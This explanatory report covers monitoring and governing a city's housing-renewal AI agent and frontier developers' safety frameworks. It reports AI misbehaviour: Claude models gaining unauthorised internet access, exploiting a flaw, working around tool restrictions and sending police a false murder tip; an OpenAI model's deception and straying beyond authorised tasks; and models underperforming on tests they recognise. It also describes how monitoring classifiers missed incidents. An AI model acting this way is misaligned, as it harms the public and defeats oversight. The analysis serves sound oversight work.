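Once the housing agent handles 50,000 renewals a month, caseworkers see only the possible refusals and a small random sample of approvals. The city learns about everything else from its records, so it has to decide what to record and which changes in those records will lead it to reassess the risks.

### What to record

IMDA advises organisations to decide what a log is for before choosing what to record, because stopping an action in time requires different data from finding a fault afterwards. It recommends giving priority to high-risk actions, such as payments and changes to database records, and monitoring the agent's exchanges with users, its tool calls and the model's reasoning separately. The housing office could then tell whether a wrong income figure came from the tenant's upload, the program that reads documents or the model.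 Staff can use the model's reasoning to decide where to look for a fault, but it is not proof of what happened.

For each renewal, the office could record:

- the versions of the model, instructions and tools that handled the case
- every tool call, including those that the access controls blocked
- who approved or changed the decision, and which documents they opened
- what happened to the household afterwards, including payments, appeals and arrears

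Blocked calls can give early warning that an agent is attempting things outside its task. Outcomes for households are the hardest data to collect, because they are recorded in other departments' systems and may take weeks to appear. Without them, an agent that sends wrong refusals on time would appear to be working well.

IMDA also recommends that nobody be able to delete records of failures. A permanent log containing bank details would conflict with tenants' right to have their data erased, so the city could keep only reference codes in the log, store the documents separately, and delete them on the normal schedule.

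### Setting alert thresholds

The simplest alert is a fixed rule, such as one that goes off when the agent tries to open a file outside the day's list or calls the same tool 20 times in a minute. Statistical anomaly detection can find problems nobody anticipated, such as a sudden rise in document requests in one district, though many anomalies turn out to be harmless. IMDA also suggests using agents to monitor other agents, although the second agent may miss the same problems as the first.

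A more sensitive alert misses fewer problems but raises more false alarms. Suppose a program screens all 50,000 proposed decisions before they take effect, and 250 of them are wrong, as in the city's original estimate. The table compares three settings, assuming each alert takes six minutes to check.

| Setting | Alerts a month | Errors flagged | Errors missed | Alerts that are real | Hours to check |
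|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: flags 98% of errors and 10% of correct decisions | 5,220 | 245 | 5 | 5% | 522 |
| Medium: flags 90% of errors and 2% of correct decisions | 1,220 | 225 | 25 | 18% | 122 |
| Low: flags 60% of errors and 0.2% of correct decisions | About 250 | 150 | 100 | 60% | 25 |

If a missed error costs €800 to put right and a caseworker's hour costs €40, the high and medium settings each cost about €25,000 a month, and the low setting costs about €81,000. The high setting misses only five errors, which is good for tenants, but 19 of every 20 alerts would be false, and people who rarely find a mistake tend to stop looking carefully. If reviewers caught nine in ten of the flagged errors at the medium setting and only eight in ten at the high one, the medium setting would stop more errors, about 203 compared with 196. The city should therefore measure the share of flagged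 errors its reviewers catch at each setting before choosing.

Screening in two stages can reduce the number of false alarms that reach people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. A broad first scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

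An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four. It had left out a set of transcripts that also turned out to involve internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator. Changing the threshold would not have helped, because the search never covered those transcripts. The city should check regularly that every type of case reaches its monitoring system, for example by comparing the number of logged decisions with the number of letters sent.

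An alert also needs a planned response. IMDA suggests leaving low-priority alerts for a scheduled review and pausing the agent after a high-priority alert until a person has reviewed it. For a catastrophic failure, it recommends shutting the agent down and switching to a fallback.

### Four kinds of reassessment trigger

Alerts concern individual cases or short periods. A reassessment trigger asks whether the original approval still holds. IMDA lists four kinds, and the city could write at least one of each:

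- Technical triggers include model updates and changes to tools. For the city, one would be any new version of the program that reads payslips.
- Environmental triggers are changes in the agent's surroundings, such as a large local employer closing and thousands of tenants applying at once.
- Performance triggers include unusual behaviour and declining results, such as two serious errors in a month's random sample.
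- Regulatory triggers are changes in what the law requires, such as a new income limit or a new form of impact assessment.

The last example is already in preparation. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission is consulting on a fundamental rights impact assessment template that deployers will have to use once it is final.

IMDA sorts changes by risk to decide how much review each one needs. Minor changes, such as refinements to a prompt, may get a light review. Material changes, such as a model update or an adjustment to the agent's autonomy, may need a full governance review. Critical changes, which affect high-stakes decisions, may require an immediate new risk assessment.

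These classes overlap. A new model in an agent that helps decide who keeps their rent support is both a material and a critical change, so the city should apply the stricter process. Labelling a change "minor" in advance is also risky. IMDA warns that small modifications can have larger effects as a system becomes more complex. The city could test every change on a fixed set of past files and move it to a higher class if the decisions differ.

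### Drift without a deliberate change

An agent's behaviour can also change when nobody has altered it. Nannini and colleagues call this "runtime behavioural drift", and Reed and colleagues adopt the term to describe how an agent's pattern of behaviour shifts as its interactions accumulate. The housing agent, for example, might start treating ordinary cases as suspect after its memory fills with notes from difficult ones. An agent that hasn't changed can also get more cases wrong because its inputs have changed, such as when an employer redesigns its payslips or advisers teach tenants to phrase their applications differently.

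The city can distinguish these causes by running the same 300 past files through the agent every week, once with its current memory and once with an empty one. If only the runs with current memory get worse, memory is the likely cause. If both get worse, somebody has probably changed the model or a tool without telling the city. If the results on old files stay the same while live errors rise, the cases or the people have changed.

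Slow drift is hard to see in monthly figures. Suppose needless requests for documents rise from 5% of cases to 6%, affecting 500 more households a month. An auditor who checks 1,000 random cases a month would then expect to find 60 needless requests instead of 50. An alarm set at 66 would go off by chance in about 1.5% of months if the rate were still 5%, but would detect the rise in only about 23% of months. If the auditor adds up six months of checks and sets the alarm at 338, the chance of a false alarm stays the same and the chance of detection rises to 89%. The city needs both alarms, because a sudden failure would do far more harm than slow drift if it went unnoticed for six months.

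### Where the law draws the line

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified after release, even if the system stays with the same customer (Article 43(4)). A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose (Article 3(23)). For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

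The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical devices that use AI. A 2022 law lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should describe the planned modifications, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission. For example, it might retrain its tumour-detection software on scans from another type of machine, provided that accuracy stays above a stated level.

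| | EU AI Act | FDA change control plan |
|---|---|---|
| What a supplier may change without new approval | Changes planned in the original assessment, and unplanned ones that affect neither compliance nor purpose | The specific modifications in the authorised plan, if they pass its tests; other changes too minor to need a submission |
| What needs new approval | Unplanned changes that affect compliance or alter the purpose | Changes to the intended use, and significant changes outside the plan |
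| Who reviews the plan | Usually the provider itself for Annex III systems; an outside body for many regulated products | The FDA |

"Approval" is therefore weaker for the housing agent than for a medical device, because the agent's supplier would normally carry out both the original conformity assessment and any new one, without a regulator deciding whether the planned changes were reasonable.

Article 72 also requires providers of high-risk systems to have a plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout the systems' lifetime, including data from deployers, and to check that the systems still comply. Where relevant, the analysis must cover interaction with other AI systems, such as the agent that handles school meals. This duty is more useful for drift than Article 3(23), under which it is debatable whether a slowly filling memory is a "change". If monitoring shows that a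 system no longer complies, the provider must correct it either way.

### Do planned changes suit agents?

Supporters of planned changes can point out that if every update needed a full new assessment, suppliers would have a reason to keep running an old model with known faults. A plan also makes suppliers think about testing before they are under pressure to release.

Agents fit this approach less well than scanners do. A tumour detector has one task and a set of scans with known answers, while an agent may reach the same goal by many routes and use tools that other companies change without notice. The supplier also seldom trains the model. It may know that a replacement will arrive next year but not what the new model will be able to do, so it cannot describe the modification as the FDA expects. The EU exemption covers systems that "continue to learn", but most agents run on a model that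 stays fixed until somebody replaces it. A supplier could argue that a replacement it planned for falls outside the definition in Article 3(23) anyway, but that reading is untested.

A plan for an agent could instead fix the tests and the limits. The housing supplier might be allowed to install any model that passes, but not to add a tool, a permission or a new type of decision. Repeated updates make this approach less safe because they give unsafe versions more chances to pass by luck. A version with a serious-error rate of 0.1%, ten times the council's limit, has a 5% chance of processing 3,000 past files without a serious error. If the supplier submitted twelve such versions in a year, there is a 46% chance that at least one would pass. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and require new files each time, and every new model should start with a small share of live cases.

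### Responding to an incident

Some failures will happen despite precautions, so the city should know beforehand who does what in response. Suppose an outside address service changes the order of its data fields, and the agent sends 400 renewal letters to tenants' previous addresses. The letters contain income details and a reply deadline.

The city should first contain the failure by stopping as little of the system as possible. Here that means holding all letters while existing payments continue. Some failures need an automatic stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. The city should also save the logs and the faulty version before anyone repairs the system.

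Next, the city should notify others without waiting for a full explanation of the incident. Because strangers may have read the letters, the GDPR requires the city to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk to tenants is high, the city must tell them too. It should also tell the supplier, because other customers may use the same address service.

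To find the cause, staff can replay one failed case with the old and new versions of each component, then search the logs for every case with the same fault. The city should use the results to restore any lost support and extend the deadline for all 400 households without waiting for appeals, because a tenant whose letter went astray may not know there was anything to appeal against.

Finally, the city should revise its controls. It could have ordinary software compare each address with the tenancy record, and add the 400 cases to its test files. IMDA recommends feeding monitoring findings back into tests and training data. Reed and colleagues found that all the regulatory systems they studied included monitoring for failure and improving safeguards, but a team that has just restored a service can easily skip the improvement stage.

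### Reporting deadlines

Laws on AI incidents set different deadlines, and they cover different companies and harms.

| Law | Who must report | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
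| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | "Critical safety incidents", such as injury from a loss of control over a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | A similar class of critical safety incidents | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |

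Only the EU Act is likely to cover a housing agent. If the agent discriminated against tenants with disabilities, for example, that could be a serious incident, and the city would have to inform the supplier immediately and then the authorities. The two American laws concern much rarer and larger dangers, so wrongful refusals of rent support would not count under either, however many there were.

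A short reporting deadline means regulators learn of an incident while they can still act on it, but the report may contain little beyond the fact that something went wrong. The EU AI Act therefore allows an incomplete first report. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not change the system in ways that could affect later analysis of the causes.

None of these deadlines covers how quickly an organisation should stop the harm. The housing agent would handle about 25,000 more renewals in 15 days.

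### Anthropic's unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, and worked around restrictions on data and its own tools. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it notified each agency.

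In the best-known case, a model that was making up and carrying out sample tasks on random web pages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip marked as spam and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) says Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. A technical block on all submissions would not have required anyone to think of each kind of submission in advance.

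The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The model sent the tip on 18 July. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and that the police heard on 7 October (8 October in Anthropic's own report). Detection took 72 days and notification another nine. Nine days would have met a 15-day deadline but missed a 72-hour one, although the tip probably fell outside all three laws in the table. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 72 days, because even the strictest deadline starts only once the company knows about the incident.

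Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is a strong form of containment, but it makes the tests less realistic. IMDA advises organisations to weigh realism against the danger of giving agents early access to tools that affect the real world. The suspension was reasonable, given that Anthropic had taken ten weeks to notice a false murder tip.

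It is harder to judge whether the problem is solved. Anthropic says its new tools blocked every case in the report in testing, but a tool built after an incident should catch that incident, and the next one may look different. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether such behaviour is common. Publishing the cases was still more useful than keeping them private. According to Uuk, the European Commission has now asked Anthropic and OpenAI how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and how the companies changed their risk assessments.

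### A new model for the housing agent

Suppose the housing agent has been running at full volume for a year when its supplier announces a model update. The model's developer will withdraw the old version in three months, but the city's staged plan needs nine months of live use to show that an agent is within the council's limit of five wrong decisions a month. The earlier results came from the old model, and caseworkers cannot take back all 50,000 renewals.

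The city can gather evidence faster by running both models on every case. Only the old model's decisions take effect, and staff review the cases where the two disagree. In the first month the models disagree on 600 cases, and reviewing them takes about 60 hours. The new model is usually right, but it makes nine serious errors that the old one avoided, all in the files of seasonal workers. In the second month it makes more of these errors, again only in those files.

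Seasonal workers account for about 1,000 files a month. Among the other 98,000 cases over the two months, the new model made no serious error that the old one avoided, so by the rule of three it should make at most one or two such errors a month. The comparison cannot reveal mistakes that both models make. The old model's record suggests at most five of those a month, so the total could reach six or seven, slightly over the limit.

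The supplier also has to determine whether the update legally counts as a substantial modification. It can argue that the update does not if its original conformity assessment planned for new models that pass these tests. Otherwise, once the high-risk rules apply, it may have to complete a new assessment within the same three months.

The city could reasonably adopt the new model for everyone except seasonal workers, and double its random sample of approvals for the first few months because the worst case is over the limit. Caseworkers would decide the seasonal workers' renewals, which would take at least 100 more hours a month. The council has to agree to pay for those hours before the old model disappears. If it won't, the city should extend seasonal workers' existing support until the supplier corrects the fault and the new version passes the same comparison against caseworkers' decisions.

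## Adjusting safeguards as models become more capable

The company that trained the housing agent's model decides when to replace it and whether the replacement is safe to release. The city can test whether a new model reads payslips correctly, but not whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. Developers of the most capable models manage dangers this serious with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards must apply. These thresholds resemble the city's reassessment triggers, except that they should take effect before the model has harmed anyone.

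### How a capability threshold works

A developer first names a dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons, and then chooses a test for it. Nobody can safely test the whole process, so testers use substitutes. For example, they compare how well novices plan laboratory work with and without the model.

The developer also has to set the level of capability at which ordinary safeguards are no longer enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new weapon of that kind.

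Each level needs its own safeguards. For the lower level, Anthropic uses automatic filters, exemptions for trusted users only, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model. The developer also names the people who decide whether a model has reached a level and whether the safeguards are good enough.

Capability tests are usually the weakest part of deciding when to adjust safeguards. A model may do badly because testers gave it too little help. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try a task several times and keeping the best answer. A model may also recognise a test and perform below its ability. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a research agenda from a conference in Singapore, therefore call for evaluations that still work when this happens.

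Developers can allow for weak tests by taking precautions before they have proof that a model is dangerous. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework, in its upcoming model Astra. Treating doubt as a reason for caution puts the burden of proof on the developer. But if tests don't improve, a developer that follows this rule will have to apply its strictest safeguards to nearly every new model, and may be tempted to redefine the critical level.

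### The frameworks of three developers

The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

| | Anthropic (version 3.4) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
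| Tests | No fixed list; the company weighs all its evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months | Automated tests, with deeper expert studies where needed | Early-warning tests, followed by a broader risk assessment |
| Levels | A description for each ability | "High" if a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm; "Critical" if it could open new ones | "Critical Capability Levels", plus "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas since April 2026 |
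| Safeguards | The company's own plans, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry | For High, adequate safeguards before release; for Critical, during development as well | Security and deployment measures matched to the level |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and a separate trust | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee oversees them | Internal governance bodies |

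Anthropic used to list the controls that each future level would require. It found the lists too rigid, and now asks what argument a developer should be able to make for its model's safety. A developer can revise an argument to take in new evidence, but outsiders can't check it as easily as a list.

Critics have found similar looseness in the other two frameworks. A 2025 forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the sections on safeguards mostly don't say how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, praises the new tracked levels and a stronger security standard, but calls the governance section thin and finds that Google still relies on its own judgement.

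The levels also differ in ways their labels don't show. One sign of OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is that AI produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires only a doubling of the pace. A company could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold while remaining far below OpenAI's Critical level. It would probably be above OpenAI's High level, which requires only that AI help each researcher about as much as a good mid-career engineer would.

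### What the law adds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories write a safety framework that defines levels of risk and the conditions for accepting them. They send it to the Commission's AI Office, along with a report on each new model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's rules.

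The Commission still relies heavily on what developers tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to independently verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has begun by asking Anthropic and OpenAI about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

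California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ operations. They must follow the framework they publish, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. New York's RAISE Act will add a similar duty to publish from January 2027.

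Neither state law sets the thresholds. Each company chooses its own, and the state can penalise it for breaking its commitments. OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties, and says that its better-known Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents. These compliance documents are therefore a better starting point for finding out what a regulator could enforce, although most public debate concerns the voluntary frameworks.

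### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The threshold for automated AI research was the hardest to measure in 2026. It matters because every other dangerous ability could arrive sooner if models do most of the work of improving models.

Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

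Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power and makes its software three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

METR, the outside evaluator, has repeatedly disagreed with Anthropic about how strong the evidence was. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic added in the private version that it might plausibly have exceeded that factor, and that METR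 calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

No measurement of research progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Readers of the public version could not tell how close the judgment was.

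METR then published a fuller study, for which its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

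The true uncertainty is wider than that interval. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and performance on messier work may be improving more slowly. Anthropic did not pay METR, which makes the study more credible, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public cannot see the main reasons for METR's conclusion. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster.

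Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material. Progress depends on computing power as well as software, so doubling the overall pace means improving software perhaps two to three times as fast. Better software requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find. The model is very simple, but its result is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

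The wording of a threshold therefore strongly affects when a company has to act. A company that promised to act when AI doubled its researchers' productivity would have to do so far earlier than one that waited for overall progress to double.

### Meeting a threshold on expectation

Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, changed its position within days. It said in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it filed another amendment announcing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, in the technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reasonably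 concludes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

Acting on a forecast makes sense because security measures can take months to build. Doing so is also some evidence that the threshold influences the company's decisions, since a company about to sell shares had an obvious reason to avoid announcing a new danger. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement.

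The practical effect is smaller than the announcement suggests. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security research projects, log and analyse all critical AI development, examine its models for dangerous tendencies, and test its own safeguards more thoroughly. Much of this was already under way. The company had launched the security projects by April. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met its testing goal in October, by its own assessment, after comparing an automated system with outsiders who search for weaknesses in return for rewards.

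Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" once it concludes that the model crosses the automated research threshold. If a Risk Report covers such a model and the public version leaves out important evidence, Anthropic must have an outside reviewer examine the full report and publish comments. Because the November decision was based on future models, it is unclear whether any current model triggers this review.

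### The model OpenAI held back

Developers can also hold back a model because of how it behaves. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

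Those faults would matter to the housing office even if the model had no dangerous knowledge, because an agent that strays beyond its task might open files it has no reason to read. Capability thresholds alone would not detect them, so a developer also needs standards for behaviour.

OpenAI gave up a planned release despite strong competition, which is better evidence of restraint than a written promise. But OpenAI chose the standard, ran the tests and decided the outcome, so this one decision cannot show what it would do if a rival were about to overtake it. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

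### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The company dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. It now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of its competitors from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and will not commit to meeting its recommended industry standard alone.

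Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

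Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. But it warns that it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions hold. Rivals keep their unreleased models secret, so the promises may seldom take effect.

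OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

In November 2026, critics including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, signed a public statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". They accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Tegmark's institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, also condemns that race, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The statement's organisers also cite the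 February decision. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, is more sympathetic. It credits Anthropic with honesty about the limits on what one company can promise, but warns that other developers may weaken their commitments in response.

Anthropic's argument works only if the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than without it. Critics rightly object that every developer can believe this about itself, and if they all do, nobody pauses. It is harder for the critics to show that a pause by one company would slow the others.

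A law that applied to all developers would avoid the problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block risky training. He also proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Until such a law exists, Anthropic is asking the public to accept a weaker promise from the company while it argues for stronger rules for everyone.

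### Can a threshold bind the company that wrote it?

A developer that can change its own threshold can raise it to avoid crossing it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. All 12 describe how the company updates its policy, but only eight give conditions for halting development.

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. In 2024 it completed some evaluations three days late, then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that its staff would not have to rush. In May 2025, eight days before it first put its next security standard into effect, it removed certain insiders from the list of attackers the standard had to withstand. On 10 February 2026 it reported that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had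 reached its threshold for automated research, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

Two further changes in 2026 affected that threshold. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling overall progress, not researchers' productivity. Doubling overall progress is the higher bar by Cotra's reasoning. In July, Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For example, if a chip shortage halved the pace of progress and AI doubled it again, the pace would be unchanged and the threshold would not be met.

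The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic made these changes to avoid its own commitments. The company gave a plausible reason each time and published the changes. Some revisions tightened the policy. One in April, for example, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep Anthropic to its mission, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. If Anthropic reworded the research threshold to avoid crossing it, the attempt failed, because the company announced four months later that it had met the threshold.

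Even so, when a company revises its own safeguards, outsiders must rely too much on its judgment. In the housing office, the council sets the limit on wrong decisions, the office runs the agent, and an outside auditor counts the errors. At Anthropic, by contrast, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge the risk and propose changes to the policy. The board approves the changes after consulting the trust, which the policy gives no veto. Anthropic promises to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, and SB 53 allows up to 30 days after the change, so neither rule requires the company to disclose a weakening before it happens.

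A threshold would bind developers more firmly if they had to give notice before loosening it and the old version still applied to models already in training. They could also be required to get an outside body's approval for the change. Developers would lose some freedom to correct mistakes quickly, but they could still tighten a threshold at any time.

### What a deployer can learn from a framework

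The city can learn from a developer's framework which catastrophic dangers the company looks for, who can stop a release, and which safeguards to expect. The reports on individual models are more informative because they describe what the tests found. The city should ask its supplier which model the agent uses, then read that model's report for findings on deception and on whether it stays within its permissions.

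OpenAI's framework provides almost no evidence about the agent's everyday work. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Wrongly refusing rent support to 250 households a month would fall far below that threshold. A model can meet every condition in its developer's framework and still misread payslips or treat one group of tenants worse than another, so the city needs its own tests.

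Stronger safeguards can also interfere with legitimate work. Suppose a new filter against chemical weapons blocks 0.2% of the agent's files, perhaps because the tenants work in pest control or laboratories. That would affect 100 households a month at full volume. The city should treat each blocked file as undecided, send it to a caseworker and continue the existing payments.

More frequent model releases could add more work than the filters do. If the developer replaced its model every three months instead of every six, the city would have to compare old and new models four times a year. Each comparison takes about 60 hours of review a month for two months, so the annual total would rise from 240 hours to 480. The city could avoid this by skipping some versions if its supplier can keep each model available for at least a year. It should ask for that in the contract and find out whether the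 developer has promised the supplier the same.

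## Measuring effects on society

A housing office that tests every new model and keeps its errors within the council's limit can still contribute to a problem it cannot see. If many cities use agents that run on the same model, one fault can stop them all. Agents that each serve their own user well can leave those users worse off as a group. If 100 cities stopped hiring trainees, a profession could be left without newcomers, even though one city doing so would barely affect the labour market. Each agent a city buys also gives a few model developers slightly more power over how public services run.

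A deployer's records cover only its own cases, so somebody else has to add up the effects of many deployments.

### One hundred cities and one model

If 100 cities each run a housing agent that has a 1% chance of failing in any month, the expected number of failures is one a month, whether or not the agents have anything in common.

If the agents fail independently, about 37% of months pass without a failure in any city, and five or more agents fail in the same month about once in 24 years. The chance that all 100 fail in the same month is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. If all the cities depend on one model and that model causes the failures, all 100 agents fail at once in one month out of 100, and none fail in the other 99.

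If one city's agent failed, that city could ask the other 99 for help. Each would take about 500 of its 50,000 renewals, or roughly 50 hours' work at six minutes a case. If every city's agent failed, five million renewals would be waiting and no city would have caseworkers to spare.

A single city can't tell the two situations apart from its own logs, however detailed, because its agent fails in one month out of 100 in both. Telling them apart requires knowing which model the other cities use.

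Dividing the cities equally between two unrelated models would reduce total failures to about one month in 10,000. Fifty cities would lose their agents in about 2% of months, but the other cities' agents could take over their cases if the cities had arranged this beforehand. The cities should also check that the two models are independent, since both might run in the same company's data centres.

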